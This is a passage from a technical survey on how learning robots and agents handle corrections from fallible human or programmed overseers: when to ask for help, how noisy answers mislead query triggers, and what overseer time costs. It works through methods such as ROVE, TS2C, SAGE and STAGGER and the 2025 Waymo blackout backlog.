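An operator's takeover of a humanoid robot can contain both hesitation and a skilful recovery. *ROVE* divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, the period in which the operator adapts to the robot's posture, and the recovery. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and there is a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation period. A critic then estimates how well things can go from each state, rather than how well they go on average, by giving more weight to outcomes that are better than predicted. If half the recoveries from a state took 50 steps and the other half took 150, an ordinary critic would learn the average, −100, while one that gives better outcomes nine times the weight would learn −60. ROVE labels the 30% of action sequences that improve most on this critic's estimates as good, and the policy learns to produce similar sequences.

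Over three rounds of data collection, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which imitated every correction in the same kind of data, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and its robot often hesitated the way the operators had. ROVE's critic also learned from videos of people doing the tasks, which made it less likely to overrate a half-erased board. However, if some recoveries succeeded by luck, the optimistic critic overestimates the value of the state they started from.

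### Stopping a poor correction before it happens

All these methods deal with a correction after it has taken effect. An earlier approach changes the gate, so that a weak overseer intervenes less often where its help would not improve matters. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of a cautious overseer and a learning agent that comes up behind a slow car. If the overseer intervenes whenever the two disagree, it stops every attempt to overtake, and the agent never learns that overtaking is faster. In their method, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), the overseer is a program with its own value estimates. It takes over only if

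V_o(s) − Q_o(s, agent's action) > ε

or if several copies of its critic disagree about the agent's action, which suggests unfamiliar territory. V_o is the total reward the overseer expects if it acts now, and Q_o the reward it expects if the agent acts once and the overseer then continues.

With exact values, the reward earned during training is at most (1 − w)ε/(1 − γ) below the overseer's, where w is the overseer's share of control, weighted by how much the two policies differ. For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.2, the shortfall is at most 8. There is no matching upper limit, so the agent can do better than the overseer. In a driving simulator, agents trained with TS2C performed about equally well with a strong, a medium and a weak overseer, while agents trained with a method that intervenes on disagreement performed differently depending on the overseer's quality. TS2C can still block a good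 action if the overseer would not know how to continue afterwards, because Q_o assumes that the overseer takes over on the next step. It is also hard to use with people, because they cannot supply a value for every action.

### What counts as evidence of a bad correction

| Method | Evidence that a correction is bad | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Less reward follows | Differences too small for the critic to detect |
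| SiLRI | Human actions vary in similar states | Mistakes that people make consistently |
| BEE | Human corrections vary in one component of the action | Consistent mistakes in that component |
| OHP-RL | The critic rates the policy's own action higher | An inaccurate critic; even a clear verdict changes the weight only moderately |
| Q-OIL | The task critic finds a loss greater than the bonus | Small losses; the fixed imitation term |
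| ROVE | The result falls short of the best recoveries | Recoveries that succeeded by luck |
| TS2C | The overseer's own estimates show no clear gain from intervening | An overseer that could not follow up the agent's action |

Twenty demonstrations are enough for a first estimate of variation, before the robot has succeeded even once, which helps to explain why SiLRI learns faster than HIL-SERL. Evidence from results comes later, because a critic must first learn from successes and failures, but it can expose a mistake that people make every time. Q-OIL's tests support this. The weak simulated overseers were partly trained policies, whose mistakes tend to recur in the same states, and Q-OIL handled them better than the methods that relied more on imitation.

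The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. When people hang a knot in two equally good ways, their actions vary although none is wrong. SiLRI then loosens its constraint and loses some useful guidance, while a critic would rate both ways highly. When everyone makes the same mistake, SiLRI tightens its constraint around an action that the critic would rate poorly.

It is not yet clear which approach works best with real people. Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL against SiLRI on three tasks, and on the hardest one the two performed almost equally well until the interventions changed. The Q-OIL experiments did not include SiLRI, BEE or OHP-RL.

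## Deciding when to ask an overseer whose answers are noisy

When the agent decides whether to ask the overseer, it can avoid some poor corrections by not asking for them. A fallible overseer's answer can be worthless, so the agent may have reason not to ask even when asking takes no time, effort or money. If the overseer were always right, saving these would be the only reason not to ask.

### What one answer is worth

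Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions, one right and one wrong, and either mistake costs the same. The agent is right with probability p and the overseer with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. An answer that agrees with the agent changes nothing. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

P(agent right, overseer wrong) = p(1 − q)

P(overseer right, agent wrong) = q(1 − p)

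When the agent and the overseer disagree, the agent should switch to the overseer's answer only if the overseer's accuracy, q, is greater than its own, p. With p = 0.80 and q = 0.75, the probability that only the agent is right is 0.20, and the probability that only the overseer is right is 0.15. The agent should keep its own choice whatever the overseer says, so asking gains nothing. With q = 0.90, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.18, and following the overseer raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. One answer therefore adds q − p to the agent's accuracy if q is greater than p, and otherwise nothing.

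Two answers can help even if one does not. Suppose the agent, which is right 80% of the time on its own, asks the 75%-accurate overseer twice and switches only if both answers contradict it. It then corrects a mistake in 0.20 × 0.75² = 11.25% of cases and abandons a right choice in 0.80 × 0.25² = 5%, so its accuracy rises to 86.25%. An agent that considered only the next question would never start asking. The gain depends on the overseer's errors being random rather than repeating when the agent asks again.

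Unequal stakes also change the result. Suppose a robot is 80% sure that its path is clear. The penalty is 10 for driving into an obstacle and 1 for stopping needlessly. Without advice the robot should stop, because its expected penalty is 0.8 for stopping and 2 for driving on. The table shows what happens if it asks the overseer who is right 75% of the time, with penalties weighted by the probability of each answer.

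| Answer | Probability of this answer and a clear path | Probability of this answer and a blocked path | Cost of driving on | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "Blocked" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The robot should now do what the overseer says, at a total cost of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The answer is worth 0.1, so the robot should ask whenever the question costs less than that. The same overseer's answer was worth nothing when the stakes were equal, because no single answer could change the robot's choice.

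Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply this reasoning to a robot that has just failed at a task. It can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person for the cause. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a vague answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a vague answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. In simplified form, their rule is to ask if

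p < (q_c − c/w) / (q_c + q_w)

Here p is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, q_c and q_w are the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer, c is the cost of a question, and w is the extra cost of a wrong repair. With these numbers, the robot should ask if it is less than 59% sure of its diagnosis. This threshold rises to 82% if a question costs 1 and falls to 24% if it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

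Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six fairly small open vision-language models, using simulated failures. None adjusted properly to the penalty for asking. Three asked almost every time, even at a penalty of 10, and one asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even at a penalty of 1. Four models did no better unaided than always guessing the most common cause, but were right 70% to 81% of the time after asking. When the scripted person described the cause in everyday words instead of the terms on the model's list, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. So q should be the reliability of the answer as the agent understands it.

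Sensor data is sometimes a better source than a person. When an object slipped from the gripper, a trained classifier identified the cause 98.6% of the time from the robot's force readings, compared with about 55% from camera images. Four of the six models would have done best to consult a text summary of the force readings, which cost 0.5, once asking a person cost 6 or more.

### Signals that trigger a question

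Such a rule requires the agent to know p in its current state. The models' stated confidence did not help estimate p, because on every failed grasp it was 50 out of 100 for one model and 100 for another. Most query rules replace p with something easier to compute.

**Disagreement.** The agent trains several models and asks the overseer when their outputs differ, as in ThriftyDAgger. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues) uses disagreement between value estimates and adjusts the threshold for asking based on the states the agent has visited recently. The expert need not be optimal or consistent.

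**Novelty.** An agent can also measure how unfamiliar a state is directly, rather than infer it from disagreement. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025), the agent queries the expert when the distance from its current state to the K-th nearest expert-labelled state exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that about a chosen share of the agent's states exceed it. In simulated robot tasks, this cut queries by up to 96% while the agent matched or exceeded the expert's reward.

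**Predicted risk.** ThriftyDAgger also queries the overseer when its critic predicts a low chance of completing the task. Hoque and colleagues tested the two triggers on a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder. The trained robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials when training used both triggers, 49 when it used either one alone, and 57 when the human decided when to intervene during training.

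**Variance of predicted return.** Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train one estimator for the expected total reward R and another for the expected value of R². The variance is

Var(R) = E[R²] − E[R]²

The agent asks for help where the variance of its return is high. This method needs no overseer during training, but variance is a poor measure of danger. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and the chance of success is x, the variance is x(1 − x). It is 0.25 when x is 0.5, but only 0.0475 when x is 0.05 or 0.95. Under this rule, an agent that is almost certain to fail is therefore no more likely to ask than one that is almost certain to succeed.

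None of these four signals accounts for the overseer's accuracy. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested how well such signals identify cases where handing over helps. Their overseer was another robot policy with broader training, which succeeded 78% to 81% of the time on ten simulated household tasks. For each starting position, they measured the overseer's success rate minus the robot's, which can be negative. They scored each signal from 0, for handing over at random, to 1, for choosing perfectly with hindsight.

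| Signal | Score across all tasks |
|---|---|
| Novelty, two versions | 0.50 and 0.51 |
| Disagreement between two policies, four versions | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Spread of a single policy's own outputs, three versions | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | 0.52 |

Counting demonstrations worked as well as the best signal. The signals were useful for identifying tasks the robot had barely trained on, but poor for identifying difficult starting positions within a task, where the best score after ten rounds of further training was 0.11. This was partly due to chance, since 44% of the variation in outcomes at that stage was between repeated runs from the same starting position.

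### How noisy answers mislead the triggers

An agent can be uncertain because it has seen too few examples, or because the overseer's answers vary. More answers reduce only the first kind of uncertainty, but both make the agent's predictions less confident.

Suppose an agent estimates how often the overseer says "right" rather than "left", and starts by counting one imaginary answer for each so that it has no initial preference. In a familiar state, the overseer has answered 100 times and said "right" 60 times, so the estimate is 61/102, or about 0.60. In a new state, the overseer has answered once, with "right", so the estimate is 2/3, or about 0.67. An agent that asks wherever its prediction is closest to 0.5 will keep choosing the familiar state, even though another answer there moves the estimate by less than 0.01, compared with up to 0.17 in the new state.

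In experiments reported in *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020), query rules based on uncertainty about the teacher's behaviour led to about 8% more queries when the teachers acted randomly. The paper's own method, APIL, consistently needed fewer queries.

Disagreement between models is less vulnerable to noise, because models trained on plenty of noisy answers can all converge on the same 60% estimate. With few answers, each model fits different mistakes, so the disagreement partly reflects the noise. A fixed budget like ThriftyDAgger's makes this worse, because the robot keeps asking even when the only remaining disagreement comes from the overseer's inconsistency.

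A novelty trigger has the opposite fault, because it stops asking after K labels near a state even if those labels disagree. If each answer independently has a 30% chance of being wrong and K is 5, the majority label is wrong about 16% of the time.

The variance of the return can include randomness from the environment. In one of Singi and colleagues' tests, the agent moved in its chosen direction with a probability of only 0.45 and otherwise in a random one. The expert always moved in its chosen direction, so asking near a trap removed the danger. If the expert had also sometimes moved in a random direction, the variance near the trap would have been just as high, but asking would have helped much less.

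Systematic errors by the overseer usually keep the triggers from firing. Once all the models have learned the same mistake, their predictions match and the state is familiar, so the agent stops asking even though it is wrong. A risk trigger can still fire if the agent has an independent signal of success, because its estimated chance of completing the task will fall, but asking the same overseer will only repeat the mistake.

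### Asking while the preferred answer is in doubt

In the 60–40 state, the agent can stop asking once it is sure that "right" is the more common answer, even though the answers will keep varying. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) builds a query rule on this idea and proves how many questions it needs.

They begin with separate decisions. In each round, the agent sees a state x, chooses an action and decides whether to ask. With two actions, the overseer's answer is random:

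P("right") = (1 + f\*(x)) / 2

P("left") = (1 − f\*(x)) / 2

The function f\* takes values between −1 and 1. The agent is not given f\*, only a class F of candidate functions that contains it. The sign of f\*(x) gives the more likely answer, which the theory treats as the best. Its size, |f\*(x)|, is the margin, the difference in probability between the two answers. If the overseer says "right" 60% of the time, the margin is 0.2, and at 95% it is 0.9.

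The agent fits an estimate f_t to the answers so far. It then finds the remaining uncertainty Δ_t(x), which is the largest difference at x between f_t and any candidate still consistent with those answers. For two actions, the rule is to ask if

|f_t(x)| ≤ Δ_t(x)

If the estimate is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, so either answer could be the more likely one and the agent asks. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.1, the true value is between 0.1 and 0.3, so "right" is the more likely answer and the agent stops asking. Sekhari and colleagues call this algorithm SAGE.

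Regret here is how much more often the agent's choices differ from the overseer's answers than the more likely answer would. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, SAGE guarantees with high probability that

regret ≤ ε · T_ε + R/ε

queries ≤ T_ε + R · d/ε²

T_ε is the number of rounds in which the margin is at most ε. R is the total excess error of the method that fits f_t. For a finite class of |F| candidates, R is about log|F|. The eluder dimension, d, measures how long a sequence of states can be when each state provides information that the earlier ones did not. The bounds hold for every ε, including the value that makes them tightest.

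The proof of the regret bound has four steps:

1. With high probability, f\* is always among the consistent candidates, so the estimate is never wrong by more than Δ_t(x).
2. If the agent doesn't ask, the estimate is further than Δ_t(x) from 0. The true value then has the same sign, so the agent chooses the more likely answer and has no regret.
3. If the agent asks and the margin is at most ε, a wrong choice adds at most ε. Over all such rounds, this comes to no more than ε · T_ε.
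4. If the agent asks, the margin is above ε and the choice is wrong, then f_t and f\* have opposite signs and differ by more than ε. The fitting method's total squared error is limited to about R, so these rounds add at most R/ε.

If no margin is below ε, T_ε is 0 and neither bound grows with the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. But a more hesitant overseer, whose smallest margin is 0.05 instead of 0.5, multiplies the R · d/ε² term by 100, even if d stays the same. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that some dependence on a quantity like d is unavoidable in the worst case.

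### Why only the ideal path counts

RAVIOLI extends the rule to tasks with H steps, repeated over T episodes. The agent fits a separate estimate for each step and never sees a reward. Its reference is the ideal policy π\*, which takes the overseer's most likely answer in every state. Regret is now the reward the agent loses compared with π\*:

regret ≤ H · Σ T_ε,h + (H/ε²) · Σ R_h

queries ≤ H · Σ T_ε,h + (H/ε²) · Σ R_h · d_h

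The sums run over steps h = 1 to H, and R_h and d_h are the values of R and d for step h. T_ε,h is the number of episodes in which π\* would reach a state with a margin of at most ε at step h. States that only the agent reaches do not count towards T_ε,h, however unsure the overseer is there.

To see why, compare the agent's run with the run π\* would have made from the same start. The two are identical until the agent first chooses a different action, so it makes that choice in a state on the ideal path. If the margin there is small, T_ε,h already includes the episode. If the margin is large, the agent has made a mistake, and the fitting method's total error limits how many such mistakes it can make. Either way, the bound includes a loss for that episode proportional to H, the most the agent could lose in the remaining steps, so it does not matter where the agent goes next. The same reasoning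 limits the number of queries, since the agent can ask at most H questions in an episode after leaving the path.

Human overseers tend to be most confident in familiar situations. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a driver who knows what to do in ordinary traffic but may hesitate in an emergency. An analysis that counted every state the agent reached would require the driver to be confident in all of them.

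### Demonstrations can need exponentially more data

Before Sriraman and colleagues' work, Sekhari and colleagues proved that learning from noisy demonstrations can need exponentially more data than asking the overseer. Their example is a branching maze of H junctions, each with two exits, where only one sequence of turns leads to the higher reward. At each junction on that path, the overseer takes the correct exit with probability 3/4. Off the path, the overseer's choices give no information about where the higher reward is.

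A demonstration follows the whole path with probability (3/4)^H, or about one in 1.8 million for 50 junctions. The formal result is that at least on the order of 2^H demonstrations are needed, but the proof's calculation for this overseer supports only the lower rate of (4/3)^H, which is also exponential.

An agent that can ask questions can keep asking at each junction on the path until the majority answer is clear and then move on, so it doesn't have to wait for a perfect run. With 35 answers at each of the 50 junctions, 1,750 in total, it finds the whole path about 97% of the time.

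### The Cartpole test

Sekhari and colleagues tested a practical version of their method on Cartpole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earned a reward of 1 per step, up to 500, but did not see it. The single overseer gave optimal answers while the cart was in the range of positions an optimal policy visits, and random answers outside it.

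The agent learned more slowly per episode than with DAgger, which asks at every step, but it made far fewer queries. For the same number of queries, it did better than agents that asked at every step, whether their answers came from the same noisy overseer or were always optimal.

In other tests, two, three or five overseers each gave optimal answers in one part of the range and random answers elsewhere. The agent followed the estimate with the largest margin and again learned more per query than an agent that always asked. A variant of MAMBA, which had access to the reward, never solved the task in these tests because it relies on an overseer to finish the run, and none could balance the pole alone.

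The test suits the theory unusually well, because a single overseer's answers were noisy only off the ideal path. It did not include an overseer who was consistently wrong. The researchers also had to approximate Δ_t, since calculating it exactly is impractical for neural networks. They chose a setting for the approximation by hand, and low values mostly led to poor performance.

### When the likeliest answer is wrong

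Suppose a misleading camera angle makes an operator answer "left" 95% of the time in a state where "right" is best. The margin is 0.9, so SAGE soon stops asking and chooses "left". The theorem still holds, and SAGE has almost no regret, because regret is measured against π\*, which chooses the overseer's most likely answer. Sekhari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that π\* "may not be the optimal policy".

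*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) compares random and consistent expert errors in simulation. With an expert who made random mistakes, the agent at worst did no better than it would have alone. An expert who acted as if in a different world made consistent mistakes, and could leave the agent with more regret than learning alone.

To discover a consistent mistake, the agent needs evidence that does not come from the overseer. EDGE, by Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, uses the task reward. The expert is a control program that proposes an action at every step, so the method saves no queries. It decides only whether to follow the answer. Several critics estimate the value of both proposed actions, and EDGE scores each one cautiously:

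score = lowest estimate − κ · (highest estimate − lowest estimate)

The constant κ sets how heavily disagreement between the critics counts against an action. If D is the expert's score minus the agent's, EDGE follows the expert with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−D/τ))

where τ controls how sharply the choice depends on D. If the expert's action leads to little reward, its score falls, even if the expert proposes it every time. The choice is random for a reason. If the agent always took the action with the higher estimate, it would stop trying its own action wherever the expert's looked better, and its estimate for that action would go out of date.

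In a simulated flight task with a maximum score of 10,000, EDGE scored 9,409, compared with −6,099 for an agent without an expert. When the researchers badly mistuned the expert controller during training, EDGE scored −4,745, and a method that follows the expert for an initial period before handing over to the agent scored −6,590. In a task of controlling water levels in tanks, where the controller was already nearly as good as a trained agent, EDGE did no better than learning without the controller. None of the five methods compared was best on every task. When the expert's actions had a constant error after training, only one method, which adds a limited correction to the expert's action, scored above zero on the flight task.

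*Learning to Trust* (2025) treats asking for a suggestion as one of the agent's ordinary actions, with a penalty for each request. The agent plans with a model of how likely each suggestion is, given the state and the suggester's estimated reliability, so it can compare the value of asking with the value of acting at once. Nothing changes while the agent asks in a rock-sampling task, but in a pursuit task the target keeps moving while the agent stands still, so asking also delays the pursuit.

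## What the overseer's time and delay cost

A question takes up the overseer's time, and the agent may have to wait for the answer. Researchers differ in the units they use to measure this time and delay, and the choice of unit can change which of two methods ranks higher.

This table is for a hypothetical robot that acts ten times a second on a task of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. The labelling and switching times are assumptions.

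| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Demonstrating a whole task | 100 seconds of steering, or 0.1 seconds per recorded action |
| Labelling one state | 4 seconds to study a still image and choose an action |
| Watching | 100 seconds per run, even if the overseer never steps in |
| Switching attention | 3 seconds before each label or takeover |
| Making the agent wait | Robot time, whether or not the overseer is busy |

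A method can reduce one of these burdens and increase another. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that total oversight can grow even as takeovers become rarer, because people spend more time on labels, audits and approvals. It recommends separately reporting the effort spent on control, learning and assurance.

### Cost per run and cost per label

If the overseer's effort is counted in whole runs, no method can in general beat plain imitation of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm loses at least on the order of H/n in reward compared with the overseer, where H is the number of steps in a run and n is the number of runs. Plain imitation achieves this rate. The limit holds even if the agent can query the overseer at every step and a single wrong action reduces the total reward by no more than 1. The proof needs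 only two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

Extra labels within a run may not help. For example, suppose one run in 100 involves an unusual object, and the same decision about it recurs at all 1,000 steps of that run. Labelling every state of one run gives a 1% chance of learning the right decision. Labelling one state in each of 1,000 runs uses the same number of labels and covers the decision about ten times.

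Li and Zhang use this in STAGGER, short for "state-wise DAgger". In each round, the agent runs its current policy, the program picks one visited state at random, the overseer labels it, and the agent updates at once. Leaving out constants and the terms for the small chance that a bound fails, the losses compared with the overseer are at most

plain imitation: R · log B / N_off

STAGGER: μ · H · log B / N_int

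The first is the bound from Foster and colleagues given earlier, with R for the largest total reward in a run, B for the number of policies and N_off for the number of demonstrations. N_int is the number of labelled states, and μ, written u in DAgger's bound, is the most reward the overseer can lose from one wrong action.

Let C be the price of one label divided by the price of one demonstrated step. The money for N_int labels would then buy C · N_int / H demonstrations, which gives plain imitation a bound of R · H · log B / (C · N_int). STAGGER has the better bound if

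C < R/μ

Suppose H = 1,000, R = 1,000, μ = 20 and log B = 10, and the budget is the price of 100,000 demonstrated steps. That pays for 100 demonstrations, with a bound of 100. The break-even price ratio is 1,000/20 = 50:

| Price ratio C | Labels for the same budget | STAGGER's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 80 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 |

If the loss from a wrong action can reach 200 instead of 20, the break-even ratio falls to 5. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, the ratio falls to 1. STAGGER's bound is then never better, because Li and Zhang assume that a label costs at least as much as a demonstrated step. Since both formulas are upper limits, the ratio is only a rough guide to which method will do better.

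In the opening example, a label takes 4 seconds and a demonstrated step takes 0.1, so C is 40 and STAGGER is slightly ahead. But if the overseer also loses 3 seconds to switching before each label, C rises to 70 and plain imitation is ahead. STAGGER also needs a new run for every label, and Li and Zhang do not count the time these runs take. Each run lasts up to 100 seconds, so 2,500 runs could occupy the robot for 69 hours, compared with less than three hours for the 100 demonstrations. Li and Zhang suggest labelling a batch of states from each run as a compromise.

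### Starting from demonstrations

Li and Zhang's mixed scheme, WARM-STAGGER, discards every policy that disagrees with any step of the demonstrations, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its bound is roughly the smaller of the two above, although the demonstration part of the proven bound can be up to H times larger. Li and Zhang conjecture that this extra factor is unnecessary.

Combining demonstrations with labels can also work much better than using either alone. Li and Zhang construct a task in which the overseer walks along a cliff edge and occasionally slips onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the edge is fatal, while a wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where an agent stays stuck unless it knows the way out. Demonstrations never show the rest area, because the overseer never ends up there. An agent that starts with STAGGER keeps falling off the edge before learning much about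 it. With WARM-STAGGER, the agent learns about the edge from demonstrations and needs only a few labels to learn the way out of the rest area.

The experiments used four walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with trained programs as overseers. When labels and demonstrated steps cost the same (C = 1), STAGGER was more stable than plain imitation and matched or beat it on several tasks with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. WARM-STAGGER, which spent between an eighth and a half of its budget on demonstrations, was competitive with STAGGER at C = 1. At C = 2, it outperformed both STAGGER and plain imitation when the budget was split suitably.

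These results provide little evidence about human costs, since the cost comparison stopped at C = 2. Plain imitation also received its steps in order from consecutive runs. On two of the tasks, the main budget of 400 steps gave it less than half of one full run, while STAGGER's 400 labels came from 400 different runs. The trends were the same with budgets of 2,000 and 4,000 steps, but these still covered only two to four full runs.

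Like the bound for plain imitation, Li and Zhang's guarantees assume that the overseer is perfectly consistent (deterministic) and that the learner can represent the overseer's policy. Random errors break the first assumption. An overseer who errs on 1% of steps almost never completes 1,000 steps without a mistake, so WARM-STAGGER's filter would discard the correct policy. For plain imitation, Foster and colleagues show that a random overseer can slow learning from a rate of 1/n to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many instead of twice as many. Systematic errors satisfy both assumptions, so the agent learns them along with the rest of the overseer's policy.

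The price ratio also doesn't reflect any difference in quality between a label and a demonstrated step. In the user study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, all eight participants were less efficient when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the task. But steering for a short stretch may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately, a possibility Li and Zhang leave to future work.

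### Asking within a budget

Another approach fixes the number of questions in advance. In SPARQ, which Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose, the agent asks only when learning stalls. It tracks a measure of progress, such as its average reward or its distance from the goal, and asks if

- progress has worsened by more than a set threshold, or has not improved for P steps; and
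- some of the budget remains, and enough steps have passed since the last question.

Each question also subtracts a small cost from the reward. Muraleedharan and Anamika tested SPARQ on a simulated arm picking up a cube, with a program answering the questions:

| When the agent asks | Final success | Share of budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
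| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ, which asks when progress stalls, needed half as many questions as asking at every step, but so did asking at random. The experiment therefore supports asking less often, but it doesn't show that waiting for progress to stall is better than asking at random. The task was also easy, because the arm received the cube's position as two coordinates and only had to choose a target position in the same coordinates. Muraleedharan and Anamika argue that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly, which could matter to a tired person, but the experiment didn't involve any people.

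*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, studies an older version of the problem, in which the agent sees the reward for an action only if it accepts a fixed penalty. When the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options, the best plan is to query the reward for a while and then stop querying for good. If a query isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later, because the agent will know no more and have fewer steps left in which to use the answer.

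The worst-case regret over n choices grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards are visible. For a million choices, this is 10,000 instead of 1,000, leaving out constants. Two nearly equal options take many observations to tell apart, and each observation incurs the full query cost even when little is at stake. As with noisy answers, an agent that looks only one question ahead stops asking too early. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) treats the choice of whether to ask as a planning problem over what the agent might learn. Krueger and colleagues assume that the answer arrives immediately.

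### When the answer is slow

An agent waiting for an answer can pause, take a safe default action, or continue and correct its course later.

An agent that pauses to wait for its overseer loses time, and it can cause harm if it is in the way. Waymo's driverless taxis send questions to remote staff, who give advice but do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is enough only if few cars need help at once.

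On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's self-driving cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

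As a rough calculation, if 1,500 cars each ask one question within five minutes and 70 people take 30 seconds per answer, they can answer only 700 questions in that time. The last car to ask then waits almost six minutes. Because the questions had a common cause, one piece of information could replace many answers. Waymo responded by telling the cars about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

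A safe default avoids an indefinite wait but gives up progress on the task. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies, says several of them design their cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling off the road, if staff can't communicate in time. The report notes that this assumes the car can get there without help. During the blackout, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park.

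The report gives average one-way transmission delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median for staff abroad is 250 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres, and staff need further time to think. The companies say their cars reject outdated or dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. The report raises transmission delay as a possible factor but does not establish that it was one.

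The third option is to continue on a guess. Suppose the answer takes D steps, each step of delay costs w, the guess is right with probability p, and undoing a wrong guess costs r. Pausing costs wD. Continuing costs nothing if the guess is right and wD + r if it is wrong, so the agent should continue if

p > r / (wD + r)

With w = 1 and r = 10, guessing is worthwhile for a one-step delay only if the guess is more than 91% likely to be right. For a ten-step delay, that threshold falls to 50%. A slower overseer therefore makes guessing more attractive, as long as the agent can undo the result.

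An agent may also have work that does not depend on the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model software agents that lack a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. An agent can search old records, ask a person who is available only some of the time, or do other parts of the task. The model separately penalizes delay, searching, interrupting the person, and the person's time to answer. A question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the information and withdraws the question.

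Once an agent with no other work has asked, it should keep searching while the person is unavailable if

q · (η + w/a) > c

Let q be the chance that the next search succeeds, η the cost of an answer, w the cost of delay per period, a the probability that the person is available in a period, and c the cost of a search. A successful search avoids the need for an answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. With η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 3.3%.

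It can be worthwhile for an agent to ask sooner when it has more work it can do without the answer. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, while the same agent with one unit of work left should ask at once and work while it waits. Asking at once is the better plan for that agent even though the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks few questions is therefore not always a good one.

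### One supervisor for many agents

When several agents share a supervisor, each answer delays the others. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study N robots that share one policy and M supervisors, with N much larger than M. At each step, the program gives every robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching, and every correction trains the shared policy. The researchers measure the return on human effort:

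(M/N) · total reward / (1 + total time spent helping robots)

The C.U.R. rule sends supervisors first to robots that are stuck and need a reset, then to uncertain robots, then to those at risk of getting stuck. But at the start of training, it leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time on corrections, which improve the policy for the whole fleet.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the other rules. Its advantage was smaller on the hard task of turning a cube in a robot hand, where it also required more resets. The researchers suggest that resetting a robot that could not yet do the task only gave it another chance to drop the cube.

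In a test with four physical robot arms and two people, C.U.R. did only slightly better than the other methods. The researchers attribute this partly to people choosing differently among equally good actions, which makes a robot uncertain even when it needs no help.

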